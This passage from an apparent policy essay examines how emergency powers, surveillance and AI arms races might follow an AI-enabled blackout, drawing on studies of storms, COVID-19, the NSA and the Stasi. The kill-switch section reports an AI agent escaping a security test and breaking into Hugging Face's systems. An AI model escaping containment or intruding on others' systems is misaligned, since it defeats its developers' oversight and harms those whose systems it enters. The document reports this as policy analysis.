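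Natural disasters offer a way around this problem, since no politician can choose when a hurricane strikes. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) studied island countries from 1950 to 2020, leaving out the very large and very small ones. It focused on islands because a storm there can affect most of the population at once. It compared changes in democracy after storms with changes in years and countries without storms. In the year after a storm, an island country scored about 0.7 points lower on a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), and the effect lasted six to seven years. Storms had no such effect in the average coastal or landlocked country.

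Rahman and colleagues explain this with a simple game. After a storm, the government decides whether to provide relief and whether to rule more harshly. The citizens then decide whether to revolt. Relief gives them less reason to revolt, and an autocratic government can defeat a revolt more easily, so the government does best by doing both, and citizens accept harsher rule in return for relief. The data fit this model fairly well. After major storms, political rights shrank and disaster aid rose, but coups and national elections became no more frequent.

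The main historical example is Rafael Trujillo, who had been president of the Dominican Republic for less than a month in 1930 when a hurricane killed about 2,000 people. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and authorized him to do whatever the circumstances demanded. He kept martial law until 1934. By then he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground, and his rule lasted for decades.

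This is the best evidence that disasters can cause political decline. But the average effect is small and temporary, and Rahman and colleagues measured the effect of storms, not of emergency declarations. A national blackout resembles an island storm in that it affects nearly everyone. When Rahman and colleagues pooled all countries, they found that democracy declined more where storms had made a larger share of people homeless. The share killed made no significant difference, which fits the idea that a disaster's death toll is a poor guide to its political effects.

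Other studies point in different directions:

- Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, examined consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018. Emergencies over domestic man-made events went with democratic decline, but natural disasters did not.
- IGCC, a research institute on conflict and cooperation in California, found that repeated natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely. It blames mainly emergency measures, which can be hard to reverse.
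- Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, looked at 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. Freedom of expression and participation in civil society improved after natural disasters, though only for a short time.

How democratic a country was before the disaster may explain some of the disagreement. Rydén and colleagues included many autocracies, where a disaster can expose a government's failures and give its opponents an opportunity. After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico, the authoritarian ruling party had to recognize opposition groups that had become important to the recovery. A consolidated democracy has less room to become more democratic in this way, and it has more democratic protections to lose.

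Peltz's finding is worrying because people would probably see an AI disaster as man-made. But even for terrorism, the closest parallel to the grid attack, the evidence is thin. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways in which terrorism might weaken democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. If that is right, strict limits on emergency powers would leave most of the danger in place.

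### Do emergency powers save lives?

Emergency powers might be worth the harm to democracy if they saved many lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether they do, using natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how much power it gives the executive in an emergency, including power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property and censor the media. They compared death tolls, allowing for the number of people each disaster affected and for factors such as income and type of government.

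More people died where the executive gained more power. A difference of one standard deviation between constitutions was associated with roughly 16 percent more deaths (the estimated coefficient on the logarithm of deaths is 0.807). The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this association. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power. Broad discretion may also hinder private relief efforts.

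There is reason to doubt that the powers themselves cause deaths. If they did, the extra deaths should be concentrated in years when governments declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found no significant difference between those years and others, although this estimate was imprecise. Perhaps the extra deaths occur because countries with sweeping emergency clauses have less accountable governments, which also enforce building codes badly. Bjørnskov and Voigt also conclude that basic rights suffer more where an emergency is easy to declare, but their estimates for two indices of rights are not statistically significant. The study does not support the idea that broader powers save lives, and it is only weak evidence that they cause deaths.

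### What remained after COVID-19

Governments used emergency powers on an unprecedented scale during the pandemic. In *State of Emergency*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) count 99 countries under a constitutional state of emergency at the beginning of May 2020. That April, in *Pandemic Backsliding*, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) judged 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline and 47 at no risk. They cited Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which had contained the virus well, as evidence that governments could respond effectively without violating democratic standards.

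Those were forecasts. Most of the measures people noticed were temporary, and governments almost everywhere have lifted their lockdowns, curfews and travel bans, which were expensive and unpopular. A power is more likely to survive if it costs the government little and few people notice it. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree without a time limit. It repealed the law in June, but his government later ruled by decree under new emergency declarations, one of which cited the war in Ukraine.

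*State of Emergency*, which covers many kinds of emergency, finds that countries took longer to return to their previous condition where declaring an emergency gave the executive substantially more power. This supports the ratchet effect, at least over the medium term, and suggests that the scope of the powers matters as well as their duration. The book also finds that governments use executive decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency, so exceptional rule may continue after a formal emergency ends.

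Several US states instead cut their governors' emergency powers, as Kevin Frazier describes in an October 2026 piece for the libertarian Cato Institute. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere passed their own limits.

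These cases are evidence that state power can shrink as well as grow. Pennsylvania's governor had less emergency power after the pandemic than before it. But the reforms came after governors had used the powers, and Frazier thinks this timing made the reforms needlessly partisan. The reforms also depended on independent courts, contested elections and legislatures willing to oppose the governor. A government that has weakened all of these during an emergency would not face the same resistance.

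### Powers to shut down AI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, then proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that the act would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. The department could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend.

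This definition is broader than the usual meaning of loss of control, since it would cover the grid attack even if the attackers had full control of the model. A broad definition helps stop misuse, but it also gives officials more room to decide what counts as an emergency.

The British government rejected a similar power in September 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a "necessary emergency kill switch". The government replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). The government argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, and preferred to strengthen cyber defences. Officials were still considering more targeted measures.

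This objection is strong when a system runs on foreign computers or has already been copied widely, but weaker when it runs in a few data centers owned by one company. An American order could stop an American model even if a British order might do little.

The US government had already shown that it could affect access to a model without a kill switch. Earlier in 2026 it imposed export controls, after which the AI company Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from public access. Anthropic restored access once the government lifted the controls, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). The restrictions ended within months instead of becoming permanent. But the public lost access altogether, even though export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign buyers.

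### When a lack of powers is the greater danger

Clement-Jones argues for a kill switch because the British government has no clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. AI systems can also do damage much faster than a parliament can pass a law. The agent that attacked Hugging Face carried out thousands of actions over one weekend. If a company refused to stop a dangerous model, or could not decide whether to, a government without that power might lose the only days in which it could limit the harm.

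After an AI disaster, a government that has no specific power to shut down a model may use broad emergency powers instead. Frazier points out that many US state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made threat to life or property. Many of these laws allow a governor who has declared an emergency to suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A specific shutdown power could be less dangerous than these broad powers.

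There is also a case for making the rules before a disaster. Voigt has argued that emergency provisions can protect politicians and citizens from the urge to "do something" afterward. A constitution that already provides for emergencies gives some assurance that emergency measures will be temporary, whereas those passed as ordinary laws tend to become permanent.

Most of the evidence against emergency powers concerns powers over people, especially the suspension of rights. A power to stop a particular AI system need not suspend anyone's rights, so the studies of storms and emergency constitutions are not strong evidence against it. Officials could still abuse it by threatening to shut down a company's main product unless the company helped them with something unrelated. A shutdown could also disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on the model.

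Whether an emergency power to shut down AI is worth having depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the world faces a 1 percent risk of extinction from AI, and the power would remove a tenth of that risk. The gain is 0.1 percent of the future's value. A 1 percent chance that the government abuses the power and makes the future permanently 10 percent worse would cancel that gain. Good limits on the power matter because they can make abuse less likely while keeping most of the protection.

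### Triggers, votes and expiry dates

Frazier proposes four limits on AI emergency powers:

- **An objective trigger.** A governor would need verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's own warning would not be enough. One of his examples of a possible trigger is an AI attack on the power grid.
- **Approval by the legislature.** A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
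- **A fixed duration.** Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
- **A limited scope.** The law would list the tools available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property.

Objective triggers are most useful against exaggerated alarms. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency". He invoked no legal powers, but a second Cato Institute article warned that such language could make people less willing to believe in a real emergency later. But officials may not know at first what has happened. When Hugging Face disclosed its breach, it could not identify the model behind the attack. If the law required a full technical finding before any action, a government might have to wait until the damage was done. A better law would allow action for a few days on preliminary evidence and require the finding before any extension.

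Making emergencies harder to declare may not restrain the governments that most need it. An earlier study by Bjørnskov and Voigt found that easier procedures led governments to declare more emergencies over natural disasters, but not over political turmoil. Strict rules can also encourage governments to evade them. The Israel Democracy Institute describes India's government using presidential orders in a way that amounts to undeclared rule by decree.

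A sunset clause makes a law or power expire on a fixed date unless it is renewed. It does little when the person who holds the power can also renew it, as with US national emergencies. Pennsylvania's rule is stronger because the governor needs the legislature's consent to renew an emergency. The libertarian Mises Institute cites a more radical proposal by the economist Friedrich Hayek that the body that declares an emergency should not be the one that gains the powers.

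Even a vote by the legislature is a weak check when the government controls the majority. The French and Israeli emergencies both continued with parliamentary approval. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because some governments ignore demanding rules. In Peltz's study, abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and where opposition parties could investigate the government. Sunset clauses and renewal votes probably work best alongside these institutions and offer the least protection in countries that lack them, where emergencies are most dangerous.

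A sunset clause can force a public debate after the immediate fear has passed, but it cannot stop a later parliament from passing the same measure as ordinary law, as France's parliament did in 2017. By the time of that debate, the government may have bought the equipment, trained the staff and filled the databases, all of which remain when the legal authority to use them expires.

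## Surveillance built to prevent a repeat

Equipment and databases that outlast an emergency law matter most when the government bought them to watch people. Suppose investigators find that five people carried out the grid attack with an AI model that anyone can download. Arresting them would not stop another small group from doing the same. The threat of prison would not deter someone willing to die, and nobody can recall a model from thousands of private computers. The government would have a serious argument for monitoring everyone, because it would not know who the next attackers would be.

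### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom gives the most developed version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks only luck has kept humanity from drawing one, and no one can put a ball back once it is drawn.

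Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, no government could have controlled the ingredients, and the method would have leaked sooner or later. He thinks more than one person in a million might use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

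According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

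He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each do slight damage that adds up | Much worse global warming | Global governance |
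| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends to release | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by the first user, though this may not be enough |

Preventive policing means stopping people before they act. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies the wearer's activity and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. Weaker measures would achieve little against a Type 1 vulnerability. Halving the number of would-be attackers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because a handful of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

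Building such a system would take years, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and keeping it on standby, though he admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complained that critics often miss this and treat Bostrom as an advocate of mass surveillance.

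The grid attack falls far short of his threshold, since it would take about 30,000 attacks of that size to kill 15 percent of the world's people. The hypothesis therefore gives little support to universal surveillance after one such disaster, unless the disaster is evidence that much worse attacks have become easy. But people who had just lived through three weeks without power might support surveillance even without that evidence.

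### A remedy that could become the catastrophe

The economist Bryan Caplan fears that attempts to prevent catastrophes could lead to a worse one. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argues that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last because later leaders softened them, unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He doesn't think the regimes' policies had proved unworkable, since Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions starved. The later leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this from its officials by cutting off contact with the outside world, but it would then fall behind its neighbors, who might eventually overthrow it.

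A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because it would have no neighbors. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that one will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. He admits the figures involve guesswork. He is most frightened by a scenario in which exaggerated fears of doom persuade countries to unite and the union later becomes totalitarian.

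Caplan is less worried about surveillance. He thinks better cameras would not have prolonged Soviet totalitarianism, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the population afraid. The real threat to the regime came from officials who privately doubted it, and cameras would have done little to expose them, though AI might do better. If Caplan is right, a surveillance system in one country would be a serious but probably not permanent loss of liberty.

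The danger is greater if the monitoring has to cover the whole world. Bostrom argues that, with a sufficiently destructive technology, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for privacy, would endanger everyone. Other states would then have grounds to force it to comply. Under Caplan's theory, this would remove the main safeguard against permanent tyranny, which is that people can compare their own country with freer ones.

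Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* includes a more gradual scenario, in which governments really need surveillance to stop rogue users of AI but extend it over time to other purposes. He rates AI-enabled totalitarianism in general as severe but not very plausible, though his ratings rest on intuition.

### Why monitoring tends to stay

Once a government has paid for a surveillance system's cameras and software, running them for another year is comparatively cheap, so a parliament that would not build the system again might still renew it. Politicians who approved the spending also have a reason not to call it a waste.

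New uses would also give a government reasons to keep the system even if the original threat disappeared. Bostrom expects that his freedom tags would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and might save money overall. Detectives would come to rely on the recordings, and the agency that ran the monitoring stations would defend its budget, much as in Higgs's account of the ratchet effect.

Governments have a good reason to keep the system secret, since attackers could exploit a full description of it. But secrecy makes it hard for legislators and judges to find out if the system doesn't work. Even with full information, nobody can prove that monitoring is unnecessary, because its supporters can say that it deterred a second attack if none comes, or that it was too limited if one does. An investigator with access to secret files can at least check whether the system has ever helped to catch anyone,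 as investigators did in the United States after 2013.

### The American phone records program

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) secretly began collecting the records of a large share of American telephone calls. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. From 2006 the government relied for legal authority on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a surveillance law that Congress had passed six weeks after the attacks. A secret court issued orders for the collection, renewing them about every 90 days. The public learned of the program in 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of these orders.

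The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent government agency, published its review of the NSA's phone records program in January 2014. Section 215 allowed the FBI to obtain a company's records when they were relevant to an investigation. Techdirt (2014) quotes the board's conclusion that the NSA program bore "almost no resemblance" to what Section 215 described. The Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014) reports that the board, which had received classified briefings, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three of the five members agreed with the report's conclusions and two did not, according to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*.

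In 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected to a specific target. It could go two "hops" from the target, first to the target's contacts and then to their contacts. A later PCLOB report explained that the law excluded the content of calls, subscribers' names and location data.

Under the new program, the NSA still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to PCLOB, although these totals include duplicates. FCW, a publication on government technology, reported that the 2018 records came from just 11 targets. Those records covered more than 19 million phone numbers, an average of about 1.7 million per target.

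Over three years the program cost more than $100 million and had repeated compliance errors. It produced only 15 intelligence reports and gave the FBI unique information just twice. The NSA suspended it in early 2019 after weighing its value against its costs and errors, PCLOB reported. The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to make the legal authority permanent, but Congress let it lapse in March 2020.

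This history partly supports both sides. Bulk collection continued for about 14 years although the board could not find a case in which it had mattered, and the administration wanted to keep the authority after the NSA had stopped using it. But the program ended because of a leak, an independent review and an expiry date. It was also becoming less useful, partly because communications technology had changed. AI monitoring would probably become more useful as the software improved, so later governments might be less willing to give it up.

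### Watcher hours per person

In the past, a shortage of labor limited how closely a state could watch its people. Watching one person around the clock takes 4.2 employees working 40-hour weeks. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran one of the densest surveillance networks in history. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in a country of about 17 million, according to *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019). If all the regular employees had done nothing but watch people, they could have followed about 20,000 continuously, or 0.12 percent of the population. Divided equally among all residents, their working time came to 12 minutes per person each week.

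AI changes this by doing most of the watching. The number of human reviewers is:

reviewers = people × hours recorded per week × share passed to a human / 40

Without AI, humans have to review all the surveillance material. If software examines everything and passes one part in 10,000 to a human, each person under surveillance takes up about one minute of a reviewer's time a week.

| Population watched around the clock | Reviewers without AI | Reviewers with AI |
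|---|---|---|
| East Germany (17 million) | 71 million | 7,100 |
| The country in the grid disaster (320 million) | 1.3 billion | 134,000 |

With this software, a staff one-twelfth the size of the Stasi's could have watched every East German all the time. The one-in-10,000 share is invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of devices and computing. But if AI also did some of the reviewing, labor would hardly limit surveillance.

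Cheap monitoring can still accuse many innocent people. Suppose 100 of the 320 million people are planning an attack, and the software wrongly accuses one innocent person in 1,000. It would accuse 320,000 innocent people, or 3,200 for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that if easy nukes had destroyed several great cities, the public would probably support jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio, the software could wrongly accuse at most one innocent person in 32,000.

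### Harm that outlasts the watching

Surveillance could also do damage that remains after a later government dismantles the system. Lichter and colleagues tested whether East Germans who had lived among more informers were less trusting and poorer after reunification in 1990. A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already distrustful or poor.

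Lichter and colleagues got around this problem by comparing neighboring counties on opposite sides of district borders. East Germany's central government made almost all political decisions, but the Stasi's district offices chose their own methods, so the density of informers often changed sharply at a district border. They also predicted each county's density from the average in the rest of its district, which removed the influence of purely local reasons for recruiting informers. As a check, they compared the density of informers with data from the 1920s and 1930s and found no link to voter turnout, unemployment or self-employment.

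On average, active informers made up 0.38 percent of a county's population. The table shows the estimated effects of a one-standard-deviation increase in that share, or about 0.14 percentage points.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower (about 5 percent) |
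| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

The survey recorded trust in 2003 and 2008, well over a decade after the Stasi was dissolved. Lichter and colleagues' 2021 journal version also reports persistently lower trust. This is good evidence that the harm from surveillance can outlast it, although two decades is far from permanent. The study may understate the total harm because it compares places with more and fewer informers, and every county it covers had some.

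Stasi informers betrayed their friends, colleagues and neighbors, which gave people a reason to distrust one another. A network of AI cameras might leave those relationships intact and mainly damage trust in the government. Some of the harm could also be hard to see. *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* (Steinert, 2022) argues that surveillance reduced political imprisonment in East Germany by helping officials choose their targets and use quieter forms of repression. If so, a low number of political prisoners is poor evidence that surveillance was harmless.

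### Monitoring machines instead of people

A government could try to prevent a repeat by monitoring the equipment used to train dangerous AI. Few organizations own the large data centers of specialized chips needed to train the most capable models. Bostrom suggests a similar approach for biotechnology, where a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. Inspectors could then concentrate on those companies and leave most people alone.

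| What the government monitors | What it learns | When this becomes monitoring of people |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who owns large numbers of them, and where | Owners of home computers have to register too |
| Data centers | Which customers train or run very large models | Operators have to report what ordinary customers are doing |
| Models | What a model can do in safety tests | Officials search users' conversations for suspects |

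The distinction depends on how much equipment a dangerous model needs. If an attack takes thousands of specialized chips, a register of large owners can cover everyone capable of it. If a laptop is enough, the equipment is as common as the glass and batteries in Bostrom's example, and a government that wants complete coverage has to inspect private homes. In the grid disaster, monitoring data centers might have stopped a developer from training or releasing the model, but it could not have stopped the five attackers once they had downloaded it.

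Controls on equipment can still give defenders time. Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may at first require rare skills and machines, so that screening the people who work with them reduces the risk for several years. After the grid attack, engineers could use that time to make power stations harder to break into. If they succeeded, the downloaded model would be less dangerous, and the case for watching everyone would be weaker.

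### Whether narrow monitoring relieves the pressure

Narrow monitoring could also make general surveillance less likely by preventing the disaster that would lead people to demand it. Bostrom argues that a careful project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by replacing a more dangerous one that a government would otherwise start in a crisis. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. The phone records program gives this view some support, because a presidential review group concluded in 2013 that the NSA could readily have obtained the useful records in time with ordinary, targeted orders.

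But others worry that a narrow system makes a broad one easier to build. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who imagines cameras in every home that officials can switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey this rule for years, but the cameras would still be there if less scrupulous people took power. A legally narrow system can also reach very far. Under the reformed phone program, 11 targets led to 19 million phone numbers.

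Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance of a second grid attack within ten years, and that it would have a 50 percent chance of leading to general surveillance. The risk of general surveillance by that route is 10 percent. If monitoring data centers halves the chance of an attack, this risk falls to 5 percent. But if the monitoring also has a 3 percent chance of growing into general surveillance, the total risk is about 8 percent. In this example, narrow monitoring reduces the overall risk only if its chance of expanding is below about 5 percent. A ban on using the data-center records in ordinary criminal cases would help keep that chance low, because the police would not come to depend on them.

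## Military races in AI after a disaster

A government can inspect its own country's data centers but usually not a rival's. After a disaster like the grid attack, it would have to decide how far to restrain its own AI developers without knowing what developers elsewhere were doing. Scholars of international relations call this problem the security dilemma. The steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they arm in response and everyone ends up in more danger, even if no state wants a war. John Herz coined the term in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defense, and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

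Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. Suppose that after the blackout the government builds a model that finds flaws in power-station software so that engineers can repair them. The same model could find flaws in a neighbor's power stations, and the neighbor cannot know which use the government intends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise. Two rivals could therefore each believe they were falling behind, or each expect to win a war. Analysts disagree about whether AI favors attackers.

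### Fear of the technology and fear of the rival

A disaster can slow a military AI race or speed it up. The same event can lead some people to fear the technology and want everyone to slow down, and others to fear a rival and want their own side to hurry. A few conditions probably determine which fear prevails.

| Condition | Favors a slower race | Favors a faster race |
|---|---|---|
| Who people blame | Their own country's developers | A rival state |
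| What the technology looked like | Hard to control | Useful as a weapon |
| What defense requires | Software repairs, backups, manual controls | AI as capable as the attackers' |
| Whether states can check on each other | A pause is visible from outside | A rival could cheat in secret |

The grid attack would mostly push countries to race faster. It would show that AI can shut down a country's power grid, and at first nobody would know who was responsible. If engineers also needed the most capable models to protect the grid, pausing AI development would look like disarmament.

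An accident in which AI agents escape from a laboratory seems more likely to slow a race, but it might not. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that the major powers would voluntarily pause if tests revealed that a model could hack or operate on its own, because militaries want these capabilities.

### Tomasik's argument from war

Brian Tomasik's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) is an early account of how survivable catastrophes could lead to an AI race. Tomasik is mainly concerned with suffering in the far future, and he expects much less of it if countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) slowly and cooperatively than if each rushes to build whatever works first.

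Tomasik argues that catastrophes make war more likely by disrupting societies. War then speeds up technology, makes governments more willing to take risks to get a weapon first, and creates hostility that hinders cooperation. His evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States employed over 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project during the Second World War. India's program followed its conflict with China, and Pakistan's followed its war with India in 1971.

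This history supports the link between war and weapons programs, but it provides little evidence on whether disasters cause wars, and Tomasik gives no examples of a disaster that did. In support of premise 4, that some of the harm lasts, he roughly estimates the chance that avoiding an AGI race depends on human choices at well over a third. If he is right, a badly timed shock could matter a great deal.

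He also lists some "silver linings". One is more time to reflect on dangerous technology, which Beckstead also considered. People who have suffered might care more about the suffering of others. A common threat might unite enemies, as in the 1954 Robbers Cave experiment, in which two hostile groups at a summer camp began to cooperate once they faced problems that took both groups to solve.

Tomasik calls this last possibility "inoculation", in which a small harm now prevents a larger one later. His example is the Second World War, after which countries founded the United Nations in the hope of preventing another world war. The opposite of inoculation is a "slippery slope", in which a little of something bad leads to more of it, as the First World War led to the Second. He thinks slippery slopes are generally more common. But his example of inoculation could also be an example of a slippery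 slope, since the Second World War produced the atomic bomb as well as the United Nations.

In a 2015 note, Tomasik withdrew his support for reducing catastrophic risks other than AGI. He had come to think that some of them, such as engineered diseases, were relatively likely to cause extinction, which in his view would also prevent future suffering. This change does not affect his argument about war.

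### A model of cutting corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled an AI race mathematically in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

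Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also what its victory would then be worth to it. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays if *e* × *s* is greater than Δ, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is:

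s = Δ / e (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the leader has to halve its safety level to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent.

The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know no team's capability, including their own. The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

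| Teams | Enmity | Know no capabilities | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them. In every case compared, it is least likely when teams don't know where they stand in the race, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. This complicates arms control, since inspectors who check that a rival has paused may also reveal how close the race is.

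If teams' capabilities can differ more by chance, races depend more on skill and less on cutting corners, so the risk falls. The model is very simple, with one race, one winner and no negotiation between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, points out that the disaster at the end of the race could be one from which society eventually recovers. One survivable catastrophe could then lead to a race that causes another.

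### When enmity and danger rise together

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman fix the value of a disaster at 0, but it is easy to let it vary. Suppose that every team values a disaster at −*D*, where *D* grows as people come to see AI as more dangerous. By cutting its safety to overtake the leader, the follower raises the chance of disaster by Δ and so pays an extra cost of Δ × *D*. The leader can now afford a safety level of:

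s = Δ(1 + D) / e

Fear of the technology raises the numerator and fear of the rival raises the denominator. The table keeps the leader's advantage at 0.2.

| After the disaster | Enmity | D | Leader's safety level | Chance of a new disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| People fear only the technology | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| People fear only the rival | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 | 75% |
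| They fear both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| They fear both, and the technology more | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

If enmity doubles, 1 + *D* must also double to keep the danger the same. Public alarm after a disaster is therefore poor evidence that a race will become safer.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone, because all the players suffer it equally, whoever causes it. If a state expects its rival to go ahead at the same risk, holding back does not reduce the expected harm, so only the prize for winning affects its decision. The paper suggests sharing enough of the prize that trying to win is no longer worth the risk.

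The two results differ because one state's restraint reduces the danger in the Armstrong model but not in the later one. In the Armstrong model, a follower that cuts corners makes the world more dangerous, and a frightened follower takes this into account. A disaster would slow a race only if governments believed that their own caution reduced the danger.

One state can also fear the technology more than another. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes four situations two competing states might face, depending on the gap between them and how they weigh the harm of a catastrophe against the value of winning. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express opinion piece that applies the model, calls the last situation Subversion.

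| Situation | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because each fears catastrophe more than losing |
| Trust | Both would like to pause, but each fears being the only one to do so |
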